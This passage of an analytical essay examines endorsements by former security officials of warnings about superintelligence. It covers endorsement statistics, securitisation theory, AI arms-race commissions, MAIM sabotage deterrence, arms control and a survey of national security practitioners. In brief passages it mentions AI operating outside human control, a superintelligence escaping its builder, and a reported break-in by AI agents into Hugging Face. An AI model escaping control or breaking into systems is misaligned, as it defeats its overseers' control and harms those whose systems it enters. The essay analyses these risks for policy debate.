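if unsound: 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.00046

Four acceptances out of five would be surprising whether or not the warning is sound, but they are about 67 times more likely if it is (the likelihood ratio). The starting belief of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying by 67 gives odds of 67 to 9, which is a probability of 67/76, or about 88%.

Now suppose that the campaign asked 50 people. If the warning is unsound, about five will still agree on average, and the chance that four or more agree is about 75%. If it is sound, about 15 will agree on average, and four or more acceptances are practically certain. The likelihood ratio is therefore only 1/0.75, or about 1.3. This moves the odds that the warning is sound from 1:9 to about 1.3:9, raising the reader's probability from 10% to about 13%.

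| People asked | Chance that at least 4 agree if the warning is sound | Chance if it is unsound | Likelihood ratio | Belief, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.1% | 0.046% | 67 | 88% |
| 50 | over 99.9% | 75% | 1.3 | 13% |

The reader sees the same four names in both cases. The example uses "at least four" because a campaign may advertise only its best names. If the reader learned that exactly four out of 50 had agreed, that would be strong evidence against the warning, because about 15 should have agreed if it were sound.

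Even the result for five people overstates the evidence, because the officials do not decide independently. The four who gave blurbs had all read the same book, and none had run an experiment or seen secret evidence that the others had not. In the extreme case where all four accepted because of one shared judgement, their acceptances count for no more than one. The ratio is then 0.3/0.1, or 3, and the reader's belief rises from 10% to 25%. The breadth of the October petition has the same weakness. If an admiral and an evangelical leader both heard about superintelligence from the same few researchers, their agreement does not amount to two independent judgements, however different their backgrounds.

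Persuasive but false arguments also weaken the result, because they make people more likely to agree when the warning is unsound. Suppose the campaigners write so well that each official agrees with probability 0.25 even if the warning is unsound. Four acceptances out of five are then only about twice as likely if the warning is sound as if it is not, and the reader ends up 18% confident that it is sound, instead of 88%. The endorsements are informative only to the extent that the endorsers can tell good arguments about AI from bad ones, which is where their lack of technical expertise matters most.

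Soares reports that among people he reached through slight personal connections, almost everyone at least agreed that the book's subject was important, and most gave it a solid endorsement. He concludes that people respond well to frank arguments. But a gripping book with a mistaken argument could have had the same reception, so his account does not help show whether the argument is right. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) begin their reply to the book by questioning whether it has the evidence its title would lead readers to expect. They are hardly neutral, since critics accuse them of doing work that will destroy the world, but they have at least thought about the technical claims.

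MIRI's count of seven is much closer to the five-person case than to the fifty-person one, which favors the blurbs. With the same invented probabilities, five acceptances out of seven would raise a 10% belief to about 94%. However, Soares seems to count Spaulding's blurb as strong praise, although Spaulding told readers that they need not accept the book's predictions. If only Wolfsthal and Eddy count as agreeing that the danger is real, the count is two out of seven and the belief rises to only 22%. These figures show why readers need to establish what each person agreed to before counting endorsements, but they aren't estimates of the actual risk.

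### Political cover

Selection bias among the signatories matters much less to a politician who wants political cover. A member of Congress who is worried about superintelligence but afraid of sounding like a crank needs only one or two respectable people to cite, however many others refused. She can say she is taking seriously a statement that a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs signed.

MIRI's evidence that politicians need such cover is that they have praised the book privately but stayed silent about it publicly. In mid-2025, Soares said that none of the members of Congress who had praised it were yet willing to endorse it publicly.

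Soares also describes a dinner with an elected official at which he encouraged the other guests to say what they really thought about AI. The boldest of them suggested that future systems might help Iran with nuclear material. The official said a much bigger worry was that AI might start improving itself and wipe out humanity, which could begin within three years. If Soares remembers it correctly, the guests had been hiding their views from a politician who already shared them.

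Organisers hope to end this kind of silence by creating what the October petition calls "common knowledge". People have common knowledge of something when they all know it, know that the others know it, and so on. A hundred politicians can each be worried about AI and keep quiet because each thinks the other 99 would laugh. A public list of names helps correct that belief, even if it gives nobody a new reason to worry. MIRI wanted a "critical mass" of policymakers who felt ready to discuss the subject openly, which suggests it expected each person who spoke to make it easier for the next.

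If this is right, more serving politicians should have started to speak openly about superintelligence after the blurbs appeared in mid-2025, and especially after Mullen and Rice signed in October. Soares thought that if the campaign went well, there was a real chance that politicians and journalists would take extinction-level dangers from AI seriously by the end of 2025.

A fair test would count only politicians in office and leave out those who talk about deepfakes or cyberattacks, which were already respectable subjects. The best evidence would be a politician citing one of the endorsers after earlier declining to comment. Don Beyer's signature on the petition fits the prediction, but a rise in such statements would not by itself show that the endorsers caused it, because AI systems were also improving and getting more attention. Continued silence would be clearer evidence against the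 theory, because it would suggest that politicians had some other reason to keep quiet.

Politicians may have been flattering Soares to his face, as he acknowledges people have told him. Some may be more worried about China than about ridicule. When an interviewer asked J.D. Vance, the vice-president, whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control, he said he didn't know, because China might not pause as well. Soares took this as a good sign because he thought Vance was engaging with the real problem. But a retired general's blurb would not solve that problem.

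Soares also has a friend who helped draft SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The friend had thought a milder bill might have survived, while Soares had wanted the bill to be explicit about extinction. After seeing the book's endorsements, the friend said they were "slightly breaking" their model of the Overton window, the range of opinions people can express in public without seeming extreme. The friend was still unsure whether a bolder bill would have done better in California. This is one person's impression from before the book was published, so it is weak evidence.

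### Too many letters

Endorsements provide cover only if people still find the names impressive, and letters from former officials are now very common in American election campaigns. In 2020, 489 national security experts, including 22 four-star officers, endorsed Joe Biden, according to The Washington Times (2020), and the Trump campaign had its own letter. In September 2024, over 100 Republican former officials opposed Trump, and a second letter for Kamala Harris had about 700 signatures. AllSides' *‘Closer To A Third World War Than Ever Before’* summarises a report that hundreds of national security figures had endorsed Trump. Voters learn very little from either list when both sides can produce hundreds of names.

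In *When odious foreign policy elites rally around Harris*, published by Responsible Statecraft, James Carden attacked the two 2024 letters against Trump. He argued that many of the signatories had been responsible for disastrous wars and that any letter with certain names on it could be "safely ignored". He thought the 700-signature letter was the more serious of the two, but that its worst names diluted it. On his view, an extra signature can weaken a letter. The October petition carries the same risk because it lists both Susan Rice and Steve Bannon, and each will put off some of the people the other attracts.

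Some critics also worry about the effect on the military. Reid and Burke, in *Retired military endorsements erode public trust in the military*, urged retired leaders to refuse campaigns' requests for endorsements. Peter Feaver, who studies civil-military relations at Duke University, told WGBH (2020) that a senior military leader who comes out against a former commander-in-chief inevitably politicises senior appointments. But Feaver also found it striking that some of Biden's supporters had served in high positions under Trump and were presumably reacting to what they had seen first-hand. Few of the AI endorsers can claim similar first-hand experience. Shanahan and Beall worked on AI in government, while Mullen and Rice have not said what, if anything, they saw.

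Charles Dunlap, a retired Air Force general who writes for Duke's Lawfire blog, refused invitations from both sides in 2024. In *Should retired generals and admirals be organizing into partisan groups to influence the election?* (2024), he notes that most of the country's 7,500 retired generals and admirals never sign partisan letters. An organiser can therefore fill a page with names and still represent a small minority. Dunlap also cites Gallup polls in which the share of Americans with high confidence in the military fell from 72% in 2020 to 61% in 2024. He suspects that partisan activity by retired officers contributed, though the polls cannot show whether it did.

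In its newsletter, the Future of Life Institute gave a reasonable answer to the charge of partisanship by noting how few people would have predicted that Bannon and Rice would sign the same letter. A warning about AI can also meet the standard set by Dunlap, who objects to groups of officers backing candidates but welcomes retired officers who share real expertise on an issue without taking a party's side.

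But AI campaigners have also overused public statements. The institute alone organised or joined four in three years, starting with a 2023 call for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Zvi, who signed the petition, thinks the pause letter did lasting harm. He writes that it weakened the Center for AI Safety's statement two months later and that opponents have used it ever since to mock anyone who raises the subject.

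Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, criticised the October text more sharply, saying that any worked-out version of the policy "would not feel nice to sign". Vague statements attract prominent signatories partly because they leave out the policy's drawbacks. Tegmark replied that people rightly demanded a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that limits on child labour are far easier to put into practice. Tegmark's reply is enough to defend the petition as a way of creating common knowledge, but it doesn't make a signature good evidence that the signer would support a particular treaty or inspection system.

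Dunlap advises officers who feel they must endorse a candidate to do so as individuals, so that journalists and the public can examine their qualifications and reasons. By that standard, Wolfsthal's blurb is worth more than Mullen's signature, although Mullen held a much higher office.

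## The objection that security voices encourage an arms race

Critics fear that endorsements from security figures will lead governments to spend more on AI, take less care over it and refuse to stop before their competitors do. Because the public expects military leaders to prepare against rivals, people may respond to an admiral's warning about a dangerous machine by asking which country will build it first, rather than whether anyone should build it, as they tend to ask when a computer scientist gives the warning.

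The endorsers could encourage an arms race without meaning to. A reader who distrusts China could accept Mullen's warning, dismiss the prohibition he endorsed as unenforceable, and conclude that the United States should develop AI faster.

### How an issue becomes a matter of survival

The academic version of this worry comes from Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde, who argued in *Security* (1998) that security is a particular kind of politics that can apply to many issues. They borrowed the idea of a speech act, a statement that changes something by being made, such as "I do" at a wedding. In the process they called securitisation, a leader declares a threat to survival, and if people accept the declaration, the government can do things it could not do before.

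Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), an introduction to the theory, uses terrorism as an example. Since 2001, governments have used terrorism to justify mass surveillance and war, but they treat traffic accidents, which kill many more people each year, as an ordinary problem.

Securitisation has four steps:

1. A speaker with authority raises the alarm. This is usually a minister, a government or a member of the political, military or economic elite.
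2. The speaker claims that something threatens the survival of a "referent object", meaning a thing that people think has a right to survive. It is often the state, but it can be an economy, a religious community or the climate.
3. An audience accepts the claim. The audience can be the public or other members of the elite. Until it agrees, the speaker has only made a "securitising move".
4. The government takes exceptional measures, which break the normal rules of politics. It may claim special powers, suspend civil rights or use force.

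The theory allows that the threat may be real. Its founders were wary of security language because it can produce excessive responses that escape legal and political control. One example is the security dilemma, in which a state arms to protect itself, its neighbours cannot tell whether it plans to attack, and they arm too, leaving everyone less safe. AI fits this pattern well because a foreign government cannot easily tell whether a new American data centre is meant for defence.

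Some critics of the theory think securitisation can be worth the risk. They argue that climate change is so dangerous that governments should treat it as an emergency and mobilise the necessary resources. Campaigners who recruit generals to warn about AI are taking a similar risk.

It is also hard to tell when securitisation has succeeded. Floyd notes that scholars have questioned using exceptional measures as the test, because officials in liberal democracies do not always resort to them after declaring a threat. For example, a government could call AI a danger to the nation's survival and then pass an ordinary law on testing.

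### The same steps for AI

Former officials such as Rice and Mullen have the authority that the first step requires, and the October petition mentions a threat to survival, possible human extinction. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), a comparison of the United States, the European Union and China, treats such warnings as securitising moves that attract political attention, institutional authority and regulatory resources. It concedes that the theory explains little about how different governments turn the alarm into policy.

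The arms-race objection has a serious gap. The theory behind it predicts exceptional measures, but a worldwide ban on superintelligence would be as exceptional as a crash programme to build it. Critics need a further reason to expect the crash programme rather than the ban.

According to *High vs. Low AGI* (2025), abstract threats are easier to securitise than familiar ones because people have no direct experience to judge them by. A nurse who uses AI to write up notes can judge that software for herself, but nobody has used a superintelligence. If this is right, a respected general could have more influence on the most speculative part of the subject, where he has no special knowledge.

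The audience's demands may then depend on whom it hopes to protect. *Existential security* (Hobson, 2023) describes work on "macrosecuritisation", in which the thing to be protected can be the whole of humanity. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) used this idea to sort 25 American texts from government, technical organisations and the press. It placed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement among the attempts to protect humanity, and *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner, among the attempts to protect the nation. The essay casts the United States as the defender of the free world against rivals such as China.

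They also found a large difference between security bodies and the White House. They marked passages in each text by theme and counted the marks. Militarisation accounted for 10.67% of the marks in a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which advised the president and Congress, and 1.60% in Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Regulation accounted for 3.34% and 20.32% respectively. The NSCAI report also mentioned China 696 times.

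These numbers show that a security commission wrote about AI in more military terms than a president did. They come from a small sample that the researchers chose, and they don't show that the commission's wording changed any policy.

Their better argument is historical and draws on Nathan Sears, a political scientist who studied earlier attempts to make states treat dangers to humanity as emergencies. He concluded that the attempts failed mainly because rivalry led the great powers to put their own power ahead of humanity's safety. Buzan and Wæver have suggested that this happens because humanity as a whole lacks the kind of clear opponent a nation can define itself against. J.D. Vance's worry that China might not join a pause illustrates how quickly a question about the technology can become one about a rival.

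But Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think national fears can sometimes do good. A government that fears AI-designed pathogens might require companies to restrict what their models can do in biology, which would make other countries safer too. It might also force companies to protect their model weights (the files of numbers that make a trained system work) from Chinese theft, which would keep the weights from terrorists as well. States gave up their biological weapons programmes for national security reasons before they negotiated a treaty against such weapons.

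On this account, what people fear and how they respond matter more to the outcome than whether they want to protect the nation or humanity. Fear of the technology can lead rival states to cooperate, while fear of losing to a rival makes them hurry. The four officials' blurbs for Yudkowsky and Soares's book therefore do little to encourage a race, since they name no hostile state, while Stavridis's recommendation of a book about winning an "AI arms race" does a great deal to encourage one.

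### The commissions that called for speed

Security experts had been urging the government to move faster on AI for years before most of the endorsers spoke. Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) through a defence bill in 2018. According to The Washington Times (2021), members of Congress and the secretaries of defence and commerce chose the commissioners, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission. The commissioners told Congress in March 2021 that "we must win the AI competition" with China.

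The Debrief's *U.S. Unprepared For Coming AI Threat, National Security Commission Finds* quotes Robert Work, the commission's vice-chair and a former deputy secretary of defence, predicting at a public meeting that AI tools would be "weapons of first resort", especially between great powers. A former senior defence official was describing a grave threat to free societies, as the theory's first two steps require, and the commission's remedy was to adopt AI faster. It wanted the foundations for using AI throughout the Pentagon in place by 2025.

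NSCAI's *The Final Report* called for the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of potential adversaries in chipmaking, but also to work with competitors to reduce the strategic risks of autonomous weapons. It devoted a chapter to whether people could justifiably trust AI systems, and proposed a White House body to identify areas for international cooperation.

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* was much blunter. The first of its ten key recommendations was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" dedicated to "racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI). The commission defined AGI as a system that matches or exceeds humans in every cognitive domain and surpasses the sharpest human minds at every task. That is close to the usual definition of superintelligence, but the recommendation does not mention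 loss of control.

The commission proposed giving the government broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also proposed that the defence secretary assign a "DX rating", which gives a project national priority over other orders, to items that the AI industry needs. These are exceptional measures in the theory's sense, or close to it.

All 12 commissioners approved the report. They had received classified briefings and visited military commands, so legislators had reason to think the commissioners knew more than the public. But the case for the programme was thin. According to Martina and Tong (2024), the commission offered no specific investment strategy. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told them that the first countries to exploit rapid technological change can shift the balance of power, and that China was racing towards AGI. Helberg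 also advised the chief executive of Palantir, a software company, so he had closer commercial ties than a retired admiral usually seems to have.

Axios (2025) interviewed two of the commissioners about the proposal the February after its publication, and described a broad desire in both parties to outcompete China. According to an opinion article in Common Dreams (2026), Tegmark had responded to the commission by calling an AGI race "a suicide race". The article also quotes an executive order of November 2025 that compares the country's task in AI to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. The resemblance does not show that the commission inspired the order, because the Manhattan Project is an obvious comparison for any large scientific effort.

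The NSCAI finished its work two years before the Center for AI Safety's statement, and the call for a Manhattan Project came months before the first blurbs from former security officials. Shanahan and Mullen therefore cannot have started a race that official commissions were already recommending, though they could still be adding to it. To show that they are, critics would need evidence such as an official citing one of them as a reason to build faster.

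If every retired officer who feared superintelligence kept quiet, legislators would still hear from security experts about AI, but mostly from those who wanted to win the race.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Schmidt later argued that trying to win the race outright could be dangerous. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Schmidt and Alexandr Wang looked for a position between an open race and a ban. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, and Wang was then chief executive of Scale AI, which supplies data for training AI systems.

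*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. The idea is that a state has a strong reason to stop a rival from building superintelligence. Everyone may suffer if the rival loses control of the system, and the rival may gain enough power to dominate everyone else if it keeps control.

A state could begin with covert sabotage, such as damaging its rival's equipment or software. If that failed, it could launch open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, physically attack the data centres. The rival knows this, so it doesn't try to build superintelligence, and the same reasoning deters the first state.

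The name MAIM imitates mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which any nuclear attack would bring a devastating reply. But a nuclear power can retaliate after an attack, whereas a saboteur has to act before the rival finishes building. MAIM therefore depends heavily on good intelligence about how far the rival's project has got.

The authors deny that they are advocating attacks on other countries' AI facilities. They say they are describing a situation that may soon exist and suggesting how to make it stable. According to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Defense, Tech Leaders Warn AI Could Unleash A New Cold War*, which interviewed Hendrycks, their suggestions include:

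- agreeing on an "escalation ladder", so that each side knows which actions will provoke which response
- placing data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people
- letting rivals monitor one another's computing facilities, so that nobody attacks because of a mistake

Hendrycks and his co-authors also want the country to compete, through more domestic chipmaking and faster military adoption of AI. Hendrycks said that "we want to develop our ability" to attack data centres as a deterrent. This raises the security dilemma again, because other governments may find it hard to distinguish that ability from preparation for a first strike.

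*Against racing to AGI* (2025) does not count MAIM as racing, because mutual deterrence would slow both sides down. Its main objection to MAIM is that developers could protect their projects so well that cyberattacks and other sabotage no longer worked. Rivals could then threaten them only with missiles, which would be dangerously unstable.

A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose a state would gain V from building superintelligence first and would lose C if rivals wrecked the project. If q is the probability that they succeed, the attempt is worthwhile when:

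(1 − q) × V > q × C, or equivalently q < V / (V + C)

If the gain is nine times the loss, the state will go ahead unless it thinks rivals have at least a 90% chance of stopping it. Good protection lowers that chance (q), so deterrence fails. Rivals can restore it by threatening a missile strike, which raises the loss (C). Once the loss is as large as the gain, a 50% chance is enough to deter the state, but carrying out the threat could start a war. The numbers are invented, and the formula leaves out the chance that the builder loses control of its own system. It does show that sabotage becomes a weaker deterrent as leaders place more value on being first.

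### What arms control has to offer

Nuclear-policy specialists can reply that the arms-race objection describes only part of their profession. Some planned for nuclear war, but others negotiated treaties that capped arsenals, designed inspections to check those caps, and set up hotlines so leaders could ask about an alarming event before responding to it. Someone like Wolfsthal might therefore lead an official to think of inspections before weapons.

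Specialists have started to apply this experience to AI. *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, 2026) describes a conference that the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies held in Pacific Grove, California, on 8 and 9 April 2026. It drew more than 100 experts from governments, universities, think tanks, US national laboratories and AI companies. The organizers chose the site partly because biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA.

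The conference was about "anticipatory arms control", which means agreeing on restraint before a technology takes a military form or becomes hard to restrict. Its organisers thought the debate had split between people worried about extinction and people worried about a terrorist using AI to build a bomb. They were more interested in the risks between these two, such as an AI system misreading a warning of attack or helping a technically advanced state overcome the last obstacles to a nuclear weapon.

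The secretariat later released seven principles. One requires meaningful human control over any decision to use nuclear weapons, and another is a request for AI developers to help govern risks in advance. Shaw and colleagues also think AI could help inspectors, for example by spotting changes at a sensitive site in satellite images or by providing a digital copy of a facility to study before a visit.

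This is evidence that nuclear specialists do not automatically turn AI into a race, but weaker evidence that they can prevent one. The principles are not binding, and the organisers acknowledge that they still need to reach people who are not already convinced that AI will shape global security. They plan a second conference for April 2027.

Traditional arms control is also in poor condition. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 without a replacement. At that year's review of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, negotiators removed all mention of AI from the draft and still failed to agree on a final document. The Biological Weapons Convention has no effective verification system.

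### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Nuclear treaties work best with objects that states can define, limit and monitor. Inspectors can count missiles, and a bomb needs uranium or plutonium, which is hard to make and can be tracked. An AI model is a file, so a government could delete one copy in front of inspectors and keep another elsewhere. Inspectors would learn little even from an accurate count of models because, as Shaw and colleagues point out, the danger depends much less on the model than on who uses it, what information it can access and what decisions people let it influence.

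Detection is difficult too. Satellite photographs can show a large data centre but not whether the computers inside are training a superintelligence or running a shopping service. Shaw and his co-authors cite research by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who found that restraint is harder when a technology's military and civilian uses look alike and it is widely used in both the armed forces and the economy. An inspector would need very close access to tell the uses apart, and a government might reasonably fear that the inspector would use that access to steal its secrets.

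Computer chips are the most promising substitute for warheads because they are physical objects that officials can count and intercept. Hendrycks has proposed that manufacturers build in features that report a chip's location. But the Daily Caller News Foundation notes that Chinese military research institutes and other buyers obtained small batches of banned Nvidia chips despite American export controls. Even if officials could count every chip, they could only limit how much computing a country did, and they still wouldn't know what it was building. That limit would also weaken as developers learned to train equally capable systems with fewer chips.

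Another difference is that states controlled nuclear weapons from the start and could bargain over them directly, while private companies develop the most advanced AI, often before regulators understand it. A treaty between governments would therefore also have to bind firms that make money by moving fast.

A superintelligence, unlike a nuclear weapon, might decide to escape from the country that built it. This could make restraint easier to agree on, because a government that expected to lose control of its own system would have a selfish reason not to build one, whatever its rivals did. But a government confident of keeping control would want proof that its rivals had stopped before it stopped too, and inspectors do not yet have a dependable way to provide that proof for software.

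## Whether the endorsers speak for the wider security community

Mullen, Wolfsthal and the other endorsers may share the views of most of their former colleagues, or they may be a few unusually worried people. Until recently there was little evidence either way, because researchers had mostly surveyed AI scientists and the general public. In September 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) published a survey of 111 people with national security experience. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) describe it as the first of its kind in *AI and the Future of National Security*.

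### Who answered

IST sent 350 invitations and received 111 completed questionnaires between 30 April and 15 July 2026. The questionnaire had over 70 questions and took 30 to 50 minutes, and IST offered each person $150 for completing it. Sixteen people answered in an interview instead of online. Everyone answered questions on general risks, warfare and policy, and smaller groups with relevant backgrounds also completed sections on cyber security, nuclear weapons, and chemical and biological weapons.

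The respondents have backgrounds much like the endorsers'. About 87% serve or have served in the US government, for a median of ten years. Of those with government experience, 47% had worked at the Department of Defense and 33% in the Executive Office of the President, which includes the National Security Council staff. The group included retired lieutenant generals, Shanahan's rank, and former senior directors at the council, Wolfsthal's old post. Some endorsers may have taken part, but outsiders cannot check because the answers are confidential.

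Unlike the endorsers, many respondents still work for the government. Mauro (2026), in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, quotes co-author Bridget Williams of the Forecasting Research Institute as saying her institute had found such people very difficult to reach. Respondents could be franker with IST than in public because IST promised not to attribute answers to anyone.

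### Loss of control, catastrophe and extinction

The researchers asked respondents for the probability that AI will operate outside human control within ten years. The median answer was 33%, and 87% put it at 10% or more. Answers varied widely, with the middle half between 15% and 75%.

Most respondents also expect AI to advance quickly. Their median forecast was 2032 for a system with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains, and 2038 for one that significantly surpasses humans in all domains. Twenty people thought the second kind of system would never exist. Respondents were evenly split on whether reliable warning signs would come before human-level AI, with 39% confident and 39% sceptical.

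They were much less worried about mass death. Twenty-six percent saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050. Most gave lower figures, commonly from 1% to just under 5%. A majority put the chance of extinction within 50 years below 1%.

The same person can hold both views because "outside human control" is so broad. IST's question, as published, doesn't specify how capable the system must be, how long it must stay out of control or whether people could recover it. An AI agent that broke out of a test environment for a weekend might count. Respondents would presumably give a lower figure if the question covered only cases where people have no reliable way to regain control.

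Of the 42 people who answered the cyber security section, none was highly confident that operators could regain control of an AI system that had exceeded its intended scope in cyberspace, and 48% said it would depend entirely on how people had built and deployed it. As Mariami Tkeshelashvili pointed out at the launch event that Mauro describes, the survey closed just before news that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. People answering the same question today might give higher figures, though they might also ask what kind of escape the researchers meant.

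Shanahan, who doubts that AI's present course leads to extinction but wants precautions, is close to the typical respondent. Wolfsthal is a long way from it, as a little arithmetic shows. Take a respondent who thinks superhuman AI is at least as likely as not to arrive within 50 years, and who puts AI-driven extinction over that period below 1%. The chance of extinction cannot be lower than the chance that superhuman AI arrives and then causes it:

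P(extinction) ≥ P(superhuman AI arrives) × P(extinction if it arrives)

The left side is less than 0.01 and the probability of the arrival is at least 0.5, so the last term must be below 0.02. The respondent therefore sees less than a 2% chance of an outcome that Wolfsthal seems to consider nearly certain.

Respondents also worried more about misuse than about AI escaping human control. When they ranked AI's threats to national security, 72% put misuse by adversaries, such as AI-enabled biological or cyber weapons, in their top three. Automated disinformation came second with 51%. The closest option to loss of control was humans gradually ceding agency to AI systems, which 39% chose. The same share chose weaknesses in AI systems' cyber security. Ceding agency is a slower danger than an escape, since people may willingly hand over one decision after another. The four officials' book blurbs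 left out misuse, which is apparently the danger their profession worries about most.

### The 61% figure

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues highlight that 61% of those who answered both questions put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the maximum they find acceptable. Only 56 people, about half the sample, gave a definite answer to both, and 24% of the full sample said they were too uncertain to set a limit.

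The 61% may include people who find the risk acceptable, because respondents chose ranges rather than exact figures. Among the 56, 45% chose a higher range for the risk than for their limit, and 16% chose the same range for both. Someone who thinks the risk is 2% and would tolerate 4% could fall in the second group. Only the 45%, or about 25 of the 111 respondents, clearly think the risk is too high.

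Some people presenting the survey were less careful with it. In their foreword, Shanahan and Philip Reiner, IST's chief executive, write that a majority of respondents put the risk at or above their own threshold, but they don't mention that the calculation leaves out half the sample. At the launch, Tkeshelashvili said that respondents were "very confident" AI would operate outside human control within ten years, which does not fit a median of 33%.

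Another speaker, Melissa Hopkins of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, said that 70% thought AI already meaningfully increased the risk of biological weapons. In the published results, 33% said "already" and another 37% said within two to three years, and only 25 people answered that section. DiMolfetta's headline about officials who see at least a 10% chance that humans lose control was closer to the data, although a casual reader could easily take it as a forecast of disaster.

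### What respondents want governments to do

Respondents strongly support limits on particular uses of AI. Almost all (96%) said humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons, and 89% said AI should not autonomously control the systems that commanders use to direct nuclear forces. Smaller majorities would forbid AI from starting military action that could lead to escalation between states (70%), running cyber operations autonomously (67%) or using lethal force without human authorisation (56%). None of the red lines that Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report concerns building superintelligence, so the survey gives no basis for estimating how many security professionals would have signed the October petition with Mullen and Rice.

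Their answers to a broader question suggest that many would hesitate. When the researchers asked how to weigh the speed of AI development against safety, 38% chose a balance, 32% favoured safety and 29% favoured speed. Only 12% strongly prioritised safety. But only 10% wanted developers to prioritise general-purpose, highly autonomous systems, which are roughly what the leading AI companies are trying to build. The rest may still not want such systems banned.

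Respondents supported arms control agreements more than they trusted international coordination to reduce risk. In the survey, 61% thought the United States should pursue agreements on AI-enabled weapons, and 10% were opposed. But when respondents rated ways of reducing catastrophic risk, international coordination came last, with 44% confident in it. Testing and evaluation came first, with 74% or 79% (the paper gives both figures). The low confidence in coordination is awkward for the arms-control advisers among the endorsers. Respondents may think a treaty is worth attempting but unlikely to work soon.

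The 42 people in the nuclear section were more hopeful about smaller steps. Among them, 72% supported confidence-building measures, in which rivals reassure each other about how they use AI, and 59% supported using AI to help verify treaties. Half thought the risks of bringing present and near-term AI into nuclear command outweighed the benefits. They feared an accident, such as a false warning that pushes leaders into a hurried decision, more than a deliberate attack.

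Many written comments are about the government's own weakness. Respondents complained that agencies have too few technical staff and cannot independently test AI systems, so officials have to accept companies' claims about their products. Cybersecurity Dive highlighted the fear that this dependence would let the industry shape its own regulation. "We are fighting the war of 2023 still," one respondent wrote. In the cyber security section, 93% wanted some kind of regulatory standard but disagreed on whether it should be federal, sector-specific or a mixture.

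In their foreword, Shanahan and Reiner mainly recommend that government and companies build the capacity to test AI systems independently. They think this would serve the country better than putting more resources into the race for capability, but they do not call for a halt. They compare the survey with a problem the physicist Arthur Compton faced in 1942, when he had to estimate the chance that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere and then decide whether to proceed. Shanahan is more specific here than in his blurb. Most of the survey's respondents would probably support independent testing.

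### How far to trust the sample

IST recruited people through its professional networks, then through participants' suggestions. More than 93% of participants had already engaged with AI policy, risk or strategy, and 85% identify, analyse or plan for AI's risks and opportunities in their jobs. Military officers who had never thought much about AI had little chance of being included. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that their sample probably over-represents people who see AI as an important policy issue.

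Shanahan and Reiner write that IST designed the sample size to ensure that the group was "not overly biased in either direction". A bigger sample cannot ensure that, because a thousand people from the same networks would have the same slant.

The survey's backers also have strong views. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the October petition, supported the project and was IST's partner in it. Reiner has endorsed the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which calls for a prohibition on superintelligence, and Shanahan had recommended Yudkowsky and Soares's book. IST's policy is that supporters do not determine its conclusions, and two of the survey's four authors work for the Forecasting Research Institute. The published results also include some that would not help a campaign for prohibition, such as the majority view that the chance of extinction is below 1%.

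Funding could more easily have influenced which questions the researchers asked and who chose to answer them. IST called the project the AI Risk Barometer, and an official who dismisses AI risk might not give 50 minutes to something with that name. The researchers also showed everyone the answer options in the same order, which may have led more people to choose options near the top of each list. At the launch, the Future of Life Institute's Hamza Chaudhry asked for help for under-resourced cyber defenders, detailed talks with China and better use of existing executive powers. He did not use the results to argue for a prohibition, at least in the remarks that Mauro reproduces.

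The number of people who didn't answer matters too, but a simple calculation limits how much. If all 111 respondents answered the question about human control, 87% of them is about 97 people. Suppose that all 239 people who did not complete the survey would have put the probability below 10%. The share of everyone invited who put it at 10% or more would then be:

97 / 350 ≈ 28%

If all 239 who didn't answer would have put it at 10% or more, the share would be 336/350, or 96%. The true figure is somewhere between the two extremes, both of which are very unlikely. The view would be a minority one among those invited only if fewer than a third of the 239 held it, compared with 87% of those who answered.

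The same method gives much lower floors for more alarming opinions.

| Opinion | Share of respondents | Lowest possible share of the 350 invited |
|---|---|---|
| At least a 10% chance that AI operates outside human control within ten years | 87% | 28% |
| At least a 33% chance of the same | about half | 16% |
| At least a 10% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 | 26% | 8% |

These floors would drop slightly if some respondents skipped a question, because the researchers calculated each percentage from only the people who answered that question. If ten had skipped the question about control, the 28% would become 25%. The 28% is also a floor only for the 350 people IST chose to ask, who were in or near its networks, so the figure for American security officials in general could be lower.

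### Foreign policy experts

The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, surveyed 350 foreign policy experts about what they expect of AI and its governance in 2035. In *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, Brandt and Segal report that more than 80% expect governance to be fragmented and only 5% expect domestic institutions, such as regulators and courts, to keep up with the technology. The experts split almost evenly over who will be able to build the most advanced AI, with 46% expecting a few actors to keep that ability and 54% expecting it to spread to dozens of states and other groups.

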